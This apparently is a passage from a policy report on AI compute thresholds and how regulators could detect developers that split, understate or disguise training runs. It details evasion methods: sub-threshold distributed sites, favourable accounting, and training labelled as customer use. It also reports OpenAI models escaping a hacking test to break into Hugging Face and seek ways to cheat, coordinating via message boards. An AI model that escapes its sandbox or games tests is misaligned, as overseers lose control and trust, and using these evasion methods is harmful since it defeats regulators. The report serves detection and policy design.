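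However, the legal thresholds don't move with the frontier. If the largest decentralized run had kept growing 20-fold a year from 6 × 10^23 FLOP, it would have passed 10^25 after about 11 months and 10^26 after about 20. Growth may already have slowed. The largest published run using the method Rahman studied used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train a 72-billion-parameter model, released in 2026.

A project that invites strangers to contribute chips can hardly be secret, so it should be easy to find. Holding someone responsible may be harder, because a know-your-customer check is little use when hundreds of people each lend a few chips and no single customer orders the training run.

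### Training on many small sites

Rahman simulates a developer that buys its own chips and deliberately spreads them across many small sites. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI until it can be done safely. The agreement would require anyone whose chips together are more powerful than 16 H100s to register them. The simulated developer keeps every site below that limit, connects the sites over the ordinary internet and has up to two years.

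| Training compute (FLOP) | Number of sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent compute in a well-designed central run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last column accounts for small sites being unable to hold a large model, which forces the developer to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. At 10^26, the result is about as good as a central run with a fifth of the compute. Rahman thinks this adjustment is somewhat too large, because developers often overtrain a model on purpose to make it cheaper to use.

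The figures for the largest runs are very uncertain. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments that used at most 16 copies of a model and at most 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. He also assumes that the developer has enough good data and that machines don't delay each other. He is more confident that such a run could pass the thresholds than about what it would cost.

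These costs make the method a poor way to avoid reporting. Spending $3.8 billion on hardware to escape California's fines of up to $1 million would make no sense. Evading the EU's rules would cost less. Rahman estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about three times as much split across sites as in one place, so the extra cost would be around $20 million. A company would still find it easier to report, but a group trying to evade an outright ban would have much more reason to pay.

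No compute provider would have records of these sites, so Rahman considers other ways to find them. His ratings are judgments, not measurements.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting internet speeds | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Registering chips and checking their location | High | Medium | Low |
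| Rewarding and protecting whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Limiting unregistered memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspecting sites at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

Internet monitoring works poorly because each site in the simulation needs less than 40 megabits a second, below the average American household connection. That weakens Heim and Pilz's argument that the cables would reveal a hidden network. Chip purchases remain hard to hide, since even a 10^25 FLOP training run takes more than 500 advanced chips. Checking a chip's location is a longer-term option, because current chips lack the necessary features and many can't have them added later.

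Whistleblowers become more useful as the number of sites grows. Thousands of sites need people to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of those people could report what they know. Inspectors could follow up with short-notice inspections, since evidence at one site may lead them to the others.

The memory limit is meant to increase the number of sites a hidden network would need. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site can hold a large model and still fall below a limit based on speed alone. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore proposes registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. It estimates that a hidden network would then need five times as many sites and cost nearly twice as much. Rahman's paper, published a month later, estimates that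 the cost would rise by only about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests that governments could require registration of even smaller clusters if the memory limit isn't enough. But 16 H100s is only two standard servers, so a much lower limit would apply to many university laboratories and small companies that have never trained a large model.

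## Can a developer's own compute figures be checked?

Seferis and Fist's method for spotting split runs doesn't cover developers that own their chips, so a regulator has to start with the total such a developer declares. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) distinguish underreported models from models the developer never declares. An inspector can at least test a figure that is too low.

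### What a declared total rests on

The European Commission's guidelines describe two common ways to estimate training compute, and providers may use either or choose another. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, and H is the top speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the share of that top speed the chips actually reach. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the research institute fills its database of AI models, large training runs typically reach 30 to 50%.

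Auditors can check the first three numbers against records outside the developer's control, such as purchase invoices and the manufacturer's specifications. For a developer that rents chips, they could also use the provider's allocation logs and bills, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests for foreign cloud companies. Utilisation usually comes from the developer's own measurements, and near a threshold it can determine whether the law applies. At top speed, 2,500 H100s running for 100 days would perform about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The total would be 6.5 × 10^24 at 30% utilisation and 1.1 × 10^25 at 50%. Both rates are ordinary, but the developer would have to notify the EU only at 50%.

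The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. The 6 comes from two operations per parameter for the first pass through the model and four for the second pass that training requires. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. For models that use only part of their parameters for each token, Epoch AI counts only the active part.

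Erben and colleagues discuss comparing the two results as one check. Suppose a developer declares 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP for a 200-billion-parameter model trained on 7 trillion tokens. If it used 2,500 H100s for 100 days, their utilisation was 39%, which is normal. If the site's records show 4,000 chips over the same period, utilisation was only 24%, and an inspector should ask what else those chips were doing. The inspector can count the parameters in the finished model but has to take the number of tokens from the developer's files. A developer that wanted to cheat would therefore have to falsify both its data records and its hardware records so that they matched.

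Erben and colleagues recommend that a notice to the Commission include enough evidence to redo the compute estimate: the chips assigned to each stage, the utilisation measured in test runs, the expected rate of hardware failures, and the shortest and longest planned duration. They think a provider has all this once it commits its chips, between a few days and two weeks before the main run. They cite Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models as a good example of this detail, although it lacks full information about the training data.

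### False figures and favourable ones

A figure is false if the developer enters something it knows to be untrue, such as 2,500 chips when it used 4,000. A favourable figure uses only true inputs, but the developer takes the option that lowers the total wherever the rules leave a choice.

One such choice is whether to count recomputation. During training, chips often repeat earlier operations because that takes less memory than storing the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that reports a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The EU guidelines let providers leave recomputation out, so a provider whose chips performed 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of it repeated work, could lawfully declare 8 × 10^24 and stay below the threshold. An inspector who worked from the chips alone would count 50% more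 than the provider declared and might suspect a lie. California's SB 53 doesn't mention recomputation, so a developer whose chips performed 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, with the same share repeated, could argue that it falls below 10^26.

The Commission's 30% margin of error on compute estimates gives providers some freedom in the figures they report. Honest errors should fall on both sides of the true figure, so a provider whose estimates always turn out too low deserves a closer look. But few providers will have trained enough models near the threshold for anyone to see such a pattern.

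*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that unclear counting rules create loopholes. It calls for a standard that leaves less room for gaming, doesn't discourage safety work, and produces consistent results across companies and countries. Until one exists, the most useful rule is the Commission's requirement that providers write down their method, assumptions and uncertainties. An inspector can add recomputation back in if the provider recorded leaving it out, but can't correct for 1,500 chips missing from the file.

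### How much could the chips have done?

An inspector who doubts a declared total can calculate how much the developer's chips could have done. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP a second, and runs them at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

If the company declares one training run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, that accounts for about a quarter of the total. The other 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP is more than twice California's threshold. There may be a legitimate reason, since companies also use chips to serve customers and run experiments, and some chips stand idle, but the company ought to be able to explain the difference.

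The ceiling depends on the assumed utilisation. It is 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% and 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP at 50%, leaving between 1.5 × 10^26 and 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP unexplained. Even 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP is enough for an undeclared run above 10^26.

The calculation is more useful for clearing small developers than for catching large ones. At 40% utilisation, reaching 10^25 FLOP in 90 days takes about 3,200 H100s, and reaching 10^26 takes about 32,000. A company with 1,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach the EU's threshold, so a regulator can rule it out for a three-month period, provided it hasn't rented more chips. For the company with 100,000 chips, the ceiling rules out almost nothing, because the thresholds apply to single models and the same 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP could be one hidden training run or ten thousand lawful experiments.

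*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how a developer with its own data centre could exploit this. The developer claims that 80% of its compute goes to serving customers and 20% to training, when all of it is being used for one large run. In the example above, the company would declare 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP for a model that took 3.1 × 10^26. Chips that counted their own operations would make this harder, but the developer could still describe the stages of one run as several unrelated runs, or feed the results of earlier work into a new run as if they were ordinary data. One remedy is for an auditor to inspect the training data and attest to its digital fingerprint, which can later be compared with the fingerprint recorded for the run.

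Researchers who study international agreements on AI call the broader remedy compute accounting. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), an inspector estimates all the compute a company used and then checks what share of it the declared uses account for, ideally 100%. If the company with 100,000 chips could account for 95%, the remaining 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would be enough for a run above the EU's threshold but not California's. To check that the declared uses are real, the inspector can re-run a sample of the work and compare the results.

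The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) judged that inspectors could already verify the amount and allocation of compute, or would soon be able to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated compute accounting as moderately feasible within a year. That was optimistic. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by David (in Somerville), who claims no expertise, describes the technical tools as still not ready to deploy.

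### Logging every job

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could account for all its compute. Dean and Larsen want AI companies to be able to prove that they are slowing down by moving chips away from research that makes models more capable. The same records would help a regulator that only wants to check a declared total.

Each company would keep a database of every job on its chips, recording the chip type, hours used and dates. For research jobs, it would also record the person responsible, the code and datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For customer use, it would record the account, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output later goes into training. The company would convert everything into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and estimate how much time its chips were idle. AI systems and staff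 would then sort the jobs into categories. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, 64% of compute goes to research that improves capabilities, 19% to customers and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle.

The company would publish these shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the outside auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside capabilities research, picked at random in proportion to their compute. A hidden training run would have trouble escaping that draw. At the company with 100,000 chips, the 4% for other research comes to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days. If a tenth of that was really a disguised training job, the chance of picking it at least once would be 96%:

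1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

The draw is useful only if the auditor checks more than the company's own description of the project. It would also miss training that the company had recorded as customer use. To catch this, an auditor could compare the logged tokens with what customers paid, since a company that uses 80% of its chips to serve customers should have matching revenue.

Dean and Larsen concede that executives could lie, and that staff could run a scheme their bosses don't know about. They worry most about two loopholes that don't require an explicit lie. A company might do capabilities research on outside compute, or classify it as something else. They want each report to state that the company does neither. They also want companies to publish the reports through a channel where false statements are punishable, starting with the safety framework that SB 53 requires and moving to financial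 disclosures or a law with real penalties. Liability for the figures would give a chief executive a reason to check them.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) divides the auditor's work into confirming that the chips it can see are doing what the company claims and confirming that the company isn't using others it can't see. An auditor could do the first task perfectly and still miss a rented cluster in another country, so the log needs to come with a list of all the company's chips.

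Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't strong enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure, though this figure is their estimate, not the result of a trial. In the blog version of the proposal, they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

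If the 6% applies to all of a company's compute, it would be good enough for some thresholds but not others. For the company with 100,000 chips, 6% of 90 days' work is 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth of California's threshold but almost twice the EU's. A fixed percentage gives less protection as companies grow. For a company with a million such chips, 6% would be 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, above both thresholds.

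The log would also need a small change before a regulator could use it to check a training total. The proposed entry for a research job has no field for the model that the job helped to build, so an inspector would have to identify the model from the code and datasets. With such a field, an inspector could add up the compute behind one model with a simple search.

### What outsiders can estimate

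Outside researchers estimate a company's training compute without access to its records. Epoch AI, which publishes a database of more than 3,200 AI systems, uses the developer's own figure if there is one. Otherwise it prefers to count operations from the model's design and data, because a hardware estimate usually requires a guess about utilisation. Its hardware estimate for OpenAI's ImageGPT used a blog post's figure of roughly 2,500 days of work on one type of chip, assumed 30% utilisation, and came to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

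When developers publish too little for either method, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. It fits a curve for each test and finds the compute that would normally produce the score. A developer with better methods gets higher scores from the same compute, so this approach can make an efficient developer look like it is underreporting. Epoch AI reduces the problem by comparing models of similar efficiency. Still, a model that scores far higher than its declared compute would predict might be underreported, distilled from a larger model or well made, and a regulator might not be able to tell which.

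Epoch AI gives each record one of three ratings. Each rating corresponds to a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Rating | Margin | Range around an estimate of 10^25 FLOP | Lowest estimate whose whole range is above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10 times either way | 10^24 to 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

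Even the best of these ranges is far too wide to tell a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP from one at 1.1 × 10^25, so these estimates can't be used to find bunching. They can, however, reveal a very large understatement. If a company declared 9 × 10^24 and Epoch AI confidently estimated 5 × 10^25, the bottom of the range would be 1.7 × 10^25, nearly twice the declared figure, and the company would need to explain the difference.

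Most leading developers publish too little to earn Epoch AI's best rating for compute estimates. Epoch AI cites its GPT-4 estimate as an example of a speculative one because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. In 2025 Erben and colleagues found that, among the makers of models specialised in reasoning, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

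Satellite images, electricity use and chip sales mostly help estimate N, the number of chips. An image shows how large a data centre is and whether it is growing, and sales records limit how many chips a company can own. Epoch AI estimates power by multiplying the chip's own draw by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by about 1.08 for cooling and other losses. An H100 draws 700 watts, so it needs nearly 1.4 kilowatts in total, and a site with 100,000 of them needs about 138 megawatts, which is hard to hide. The 32,000 H100s that could reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days need 44 megawatts. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 in the same time could take only 3,200, which need 4.4 megawatts, so a run just above that threshold would be much easier to overlook.

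Inspectors can also roughly check a declaration against electricity use, because EU providers must record the known or estimated energy consumption of their models. A developer that declares 2,500 H100s for 100 days should have used no more than about 8,300 megawatt-hours. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone only weakly limit hidden computation, but that the limit is much tighter if the inspector can also re-run the declared work.

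### People who know the real number

Erben and colleagues include whistleblower protection among the ways to verify compute. An underreported run involves engineers who scheduled the chips, staff who kept the records and managers who approved the budget, and any of them might notice that the declared figure is wrong. They may also know things that meters don't record, such as whether a company stopped a run at 9.5 × 10^25 operations because the model was good enough or to stay under a legal threshold. Stopping to stay under the threshold is lawful, though, so an employee has little reason to report it.

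SB 53's whistleblower section isn't very well suited to checking compute figures. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may not include the person who runs the cluster. That person would then have to rely on California's general law protecting workers who report illegal conduct. In the EU, companies that build products on someone else's model can lodge a complaint with the AI Office if they give reasons, but they rarely know how the developer trained it.

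The Commission can follow up a tip by demanding information or testing the model. It has said that providers outside an approved code of practice may receive more of these demands, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply.

An employee can be mistaken, hold a grudge, or have worked on only one stage of a run, so an inspector would still need records to check the claim. If an engineer reports that a job labelled as customer service in March was really a training run on 20,000 chips, the inspector knows which log entries to check and can ask to see the customers' bills.

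## Have AI developers avoided thresholds so far?

Nobody seems to have documented a case of a developer splitting, moving or understating its training to escape an AI threshold. A search of news coverage, company statements, and legal and policy commentary up to 5 December 2026 found none.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most developers keep their compute totals secret from competitors and an outsider would rarely notice a false total. A case would most likely appear in the notices that providers send to the EU's AI Office or the confidential reports that developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services, neither of which is public. California will publish anonymized summaries of its incident reports from 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, but those will cover accidents, not compute.

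Developers have also had little time to cheat. None of the four AI laws could be enforced with fines before 2026.

The closest episodes don't involve evading a threshold. The engineers who flew to Malaysia with their training data wanted chips they couldn't buy at home, and no reporting threshold was involved. The best-known accusation under SB 53 is about documents OpenAI allegedly failed to publish, not how much compute it declared. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, which says that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, and didn't do so.

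### Anthropic's models under 10^26

The main new fact of 2026 came from a voluntary disclosure by Anthropic. On 4 December, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some took considerably less compute than that, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. He gave no totals for individual models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic hasn't simply left out the later stages of training.

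McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and says extra compute contributed less than outsiders assumed. He expects AI systems to do more of the research on algorithms, so progress could speed up even if training runs don't grow much.

California's SB 53 requires a public report at release only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so some of the most capable models in the world don't need one. Anthropic hid nothing and broke no rule, but someone who saw only the list of compute totals might wonder whether it had designed its models to stay below the threshold.

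There are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic has deliberately kept models below the threshold. It would gain very little, since a single model above 10^26 is enough to keep a large company subject to most of SB 53's duties. McCandlish spoke only of "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, points out that Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, may therefore have used more. A company trying to stay under the threshold would also tend to use nearly all the compute it allows, but McCandlish described some totals as well below it.

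Anthropic has also asked for a lower threshold. When it backed SB 53 it called 10^26 a starting point, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two figures. He acknowledges that he can't see the competitors' data. A company that had been shrinking its models to avoid reports would be unlikely to propose this change.

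Independent evidence fits the claim about algorithms but doesn't prove it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of model abilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more reinforcement learning. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that lawmakers were assuming better models would come from bigger training runs, just as companies turned to other methods.

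Reason Foundation similarly objected that California's fixed threshold will miss strong new models trained with less compute and still cover older, inefficient ones. At the rate it used, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, developers would take nearly four and a half years to do with 10^25 FLOP what once took 10^26. At the threefold yearly gain in Rahman's model of training runs, they would take just over two years.

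Instead of compute, a regulator could measure pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss, and on the day of McCandlish's statement, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss improves when algorithms do, so a limit on it wouldn't go out of date the way the 10^26 threshold has. But as Kaplan explains, pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A developer could stop pretraining just short of a loss limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which would be the same kind of avoidance as staying just under a compute threshold.

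### Should the line be 10^25?

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a federal AI safety law. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument. He put the leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, so the rule would cover developers whose systems are much less capable. Because safety rules have fixed costs that a rich laboratory can absorb more easily than a small company or an independent developer, he argued, the rule would help the companies that asked for it.

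Others have raised the same suspicion about OpenAI, which asked California for tougher rules in August. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who thought the request might hinder competitors. OpenAI described its new safeguards as bringing "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The strength of the objection depends on which companies the lower threshold would cover. According to IT之家, Anthropic's proposal concerns large developers. If that means a revenue test like California's $500 million, a start-up with less revenue would be exempt even if it crossed 10^25, and Sacks's worry would apply mostly to mid-sized companies about to pass the revenue line. Without such a test, he has a strong point. At the prices Heim and Egan used in 2023, a run of 10^25 cost about $35 million, which many companies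 with little or no safety staff could afford.

The hundredfold gap looks less certain. Four days after Sacks spoke, McCandlish disclosed that some frontier models had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold. Sacks may still be right about the largest models at other companies.

A lower threshold would also change which developers have a reason to avoid it. More developers would be near 10^25 than near 10^26, and some would be unfamiliar, so a regulator could learn more from watching them. But there would also be more false alarms, since most of these companies would be below 10^25 only because they couldn't afford more compute.

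### Why California got no report on Hugging Face

Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test of their hacking ability. They escaped the test environment through a security flaw, reportedly to look for information that would let them cheat on the test. OpenAI staff later described how the models had coordinated through message boards. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) says that Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes days after OpenAI's disclosure. None of these incidents triggered the California law, and OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily.

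The compute threshold or the law's definition of an incident could explain this. McCandlish argues that relying on 10^26 FLOP alone left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. That would follow if the OpenAI models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, because SB 53 only covers incidents that involve a frontier model. But he also says that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures, so he must be relying on someone else's account of how large those models were.

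The definition is a more certain obstacle. SB 53 treats four things as critical safety incidents:

- Someone steals, alters or gets into a frontier model's weights, and a person is killed or hurt.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person is killed or hurt.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. The law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one event.
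- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke that behaviour don't count.

No published account of the break-in mentions an injury or damage close to that scale, which rules out the first three. The last is arguable, because the models did get around OpenAI's controls and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that escaping through a software flaw isn't deceiving anyone, or that the break-in didn't show a higher risk of catastrophe.

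*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, but that explanation fits either reading. OpenAI's request for changes suggests that the existing definition didn't cover the break-in. According to Constantin, the company wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. OpenAI probably wouldn't have asked for that if it had thought the definition already covered the incident.

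So the definition would probably have excluded the incident even if the models had used 10^27 FLOP, and the compute threshold may have excluded it too. Changing only one might not be enough. If California had lowered the threshold to 10^25 FLOP but kept the four categories, OpenAI could still have chosen not to report the incident. If California adopted OpenAI's wording but kept the current threshold, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP could break into another company without anyone having to report it to the state. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced California's recommendations of 18 November, which include wider incident reporting.

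The legislature chose the narrower scope deliberately. According to a California Assembly committee analysis from September 2025, the bill's sponsors excluded models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits to address opponents' concerns. Scott Wiener, the law's author, now thinks the state should have kept his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

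European regulators did hear about the break-in from OpenAI. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the act. European rules differ from California's in two relevant ways. The systemic-risk duties begin at 10^25 FLOP, so they can easily cover a model that falls outside SB 53. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also expects a company to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days, even if no one was hurt.

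Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may not be reportable. For example, it is unresolved whether the act covers a model that a company uses only in-house, and a company that read the act narrowly might decide that it had nothing to report.

New York's law will require incident reports within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. But both states use a 10^26-operation threshold, so New York's shorter deadline won't help with models below it.

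No one has suggested that OpenAI kept these models small or unreleased to avoid reporting. A regulator searching for threshold evasion would have found none and would have missed the year's most serious known incident. This limits the whole approach, because a dangerous model can go unreported even if its developer has done nothing to avoid reporting.

### Do known models cluster below the lines?

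Even without a documented case, a surplus of models just under 10^25 or 10^26 might suggest that some developers had been avoiding the threshold. Nobody seems to have published a proper test for this kind of bunching in AI models, and there are two reasons to expect that one would fail.

One difficulty is the small number of models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited estimates that only a few models had exceeded 10^26 as of October 2025, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Fitting a smooth curve requires many models on both sides of the threshold, and there were hardly any above it.

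The lower line has more models around it, but still not many. Suppose that 20 known models took between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, spread evenly on a scale where each doubling is the same distance. The band from 8 × 10^24 to 10^25 covers about a tenth of that scale, so two models should be there without any avoidance. Now suppose that a regulator finds three, which is 50% more than expected. If developers choose their totals independently, the chance of three or more is:

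P(3 or more) = 1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2²/2) ≈ 0.32

So a surplus of that size would appear by chance about one time in three. The expected number is a guess, and a small error in it would change the odds a lot.

| Models found in the band | Chance if 2 are expected | Chance if 3 are expected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32% | 58% |
| 4 or more | 14% | 35% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 18% |
| 6 or more | 2% | 8% |

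The regulator would need to find about six models, three times the expected number, before luck became an unlikely explanation, and even six would be weak evidence against luck if the true expected number was three. A company may also release several versions of a model that share one long training run, and their totals will then be close together for reasons unrelated to the law. The table therefore understates the probability of finding many models by chance.

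The other problem is that outsiders don't know the totals. Epoch AI's best-rated estimates have a margin of error of a factor of three either way. If those errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP has only about a 13% chance of getting an estimate between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25. If ten developers had all stopped at 9 × 10^24 to escape the EU's duties, on average only about one of them would appear in that range in Epoch AI's data. The rest would be scattered above and below it. Only figures from the developers would solve this, and a developer that was avoiding the threshold would have little reason to publish any.

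McCandlish's disclosure shows how far off an outside estimate can be. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens of training data for each, and the usual formula gives:

6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (120 × 6.5 × 10^11) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

After the disclosure he suggested 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7.3 × 10^25 operations. Within a day his estimate had fallen from three times California's threshold to about a quarter below it. Both figures are one commenter's guesses, but he follows these models closely and had no better information.

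Part of his correction concerned the number format. An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. An outsider who knows which chips a company used and for how long, but not the format, can miscount the operations by that factor even if everything else in the estimate is right.

### Ordinary reasons for a low total

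If many models did turn out to fall just below one of the thresholds, scarce chips could explain it for those trained before 2025. Until 2024, probably no company had a training cluster larger than about 30,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in four months, so the largest models of those years would have used about 10^26 FLOP or somewhat less even if no legislature had chosen that figure.

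Chinese developers had fewer chips still. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold, although they had been much easier to hijack in American government tests than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek reported training its V3 model would need almost four years at 40% utilisation to reach 10^26 operations, so DeepSeek had no need to avoid the threshold.

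Cost has a similar effect on smaller companies. A start-up with $30 million to spend on a model will end up below 10^25 at 2023 prices, and start-ups with similar budgets will use similar amounts of compute.

Efficiency is the most likely explanation for the low compute totals of Anthropic's models, since the company could plainly afford more. But efficiency can be hard to distinguish from distillation, because the teacher model's compute doesn't count toward the student's total. Nesov speculates that one of the Opus models learned partly from the larger Mythos. If so, its total would be low and accurate but would leave out much of the compute behind its abilities.

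Changing the threshold would help distinguish these explanations, as it did with Colombia's contracts. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 FLOP, a company that was merely efficient would keep training as before and start filing reports on models of 4 × 10^25 or 7 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that had been deliberately staying under the old threshold would have to keep its next models below 10^25 FLOP, making them noticeably less capable, or start reporting. McCandlish's statement provides a rough starting point for that comparison at Anthropic, but the other large developers have published nothing similar.

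## How should an AI registry be designed to make avoidance visible?

To compare a company's models before and after a threshold change, California would need to know how much compute each model took. Neither California nor New York requires developers to file that figure, and the EU collects it automatically only above 10^25 FLOP.

### What the existing registries would contain

The EU's registry is a list of models with systemic risk, which Article 52 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish and keep up to date while protecting trade secrets. The same article requires providers to notify the Commission of these models. The public will see the models' names, but the Commission keeps the notices, which contain the compute totals.

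New York is building a registry of companies. Its registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The law, as published by the New York State Senate, bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires renewal every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. The statute doesn't require a company to list its models, so one that trained five new models in those two years might file nothing about them. A company that kept every model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP would not be a frontier developer and would never register.

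Researchers have proposed registries that would record more. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, argued that the public couldn't tell who was responsible for the benefits and risks of generative AI, and that governments should start by collecting basic information through simple registration. McKernon and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed in more detail that each country keep a central database of its most advanced models, including their size and the compute and data used to train them. They would enforce registration mainly by requiring other businesses to use only registered models, and secondarily through fines.

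A developer that failed to register would lose customers, which is a strong incentive to register. But a customer who finds a model missing from the database can't tell whether the developer broke the law or the model was too small to need an entry. The rule would work better if smaller models also had a registration number.

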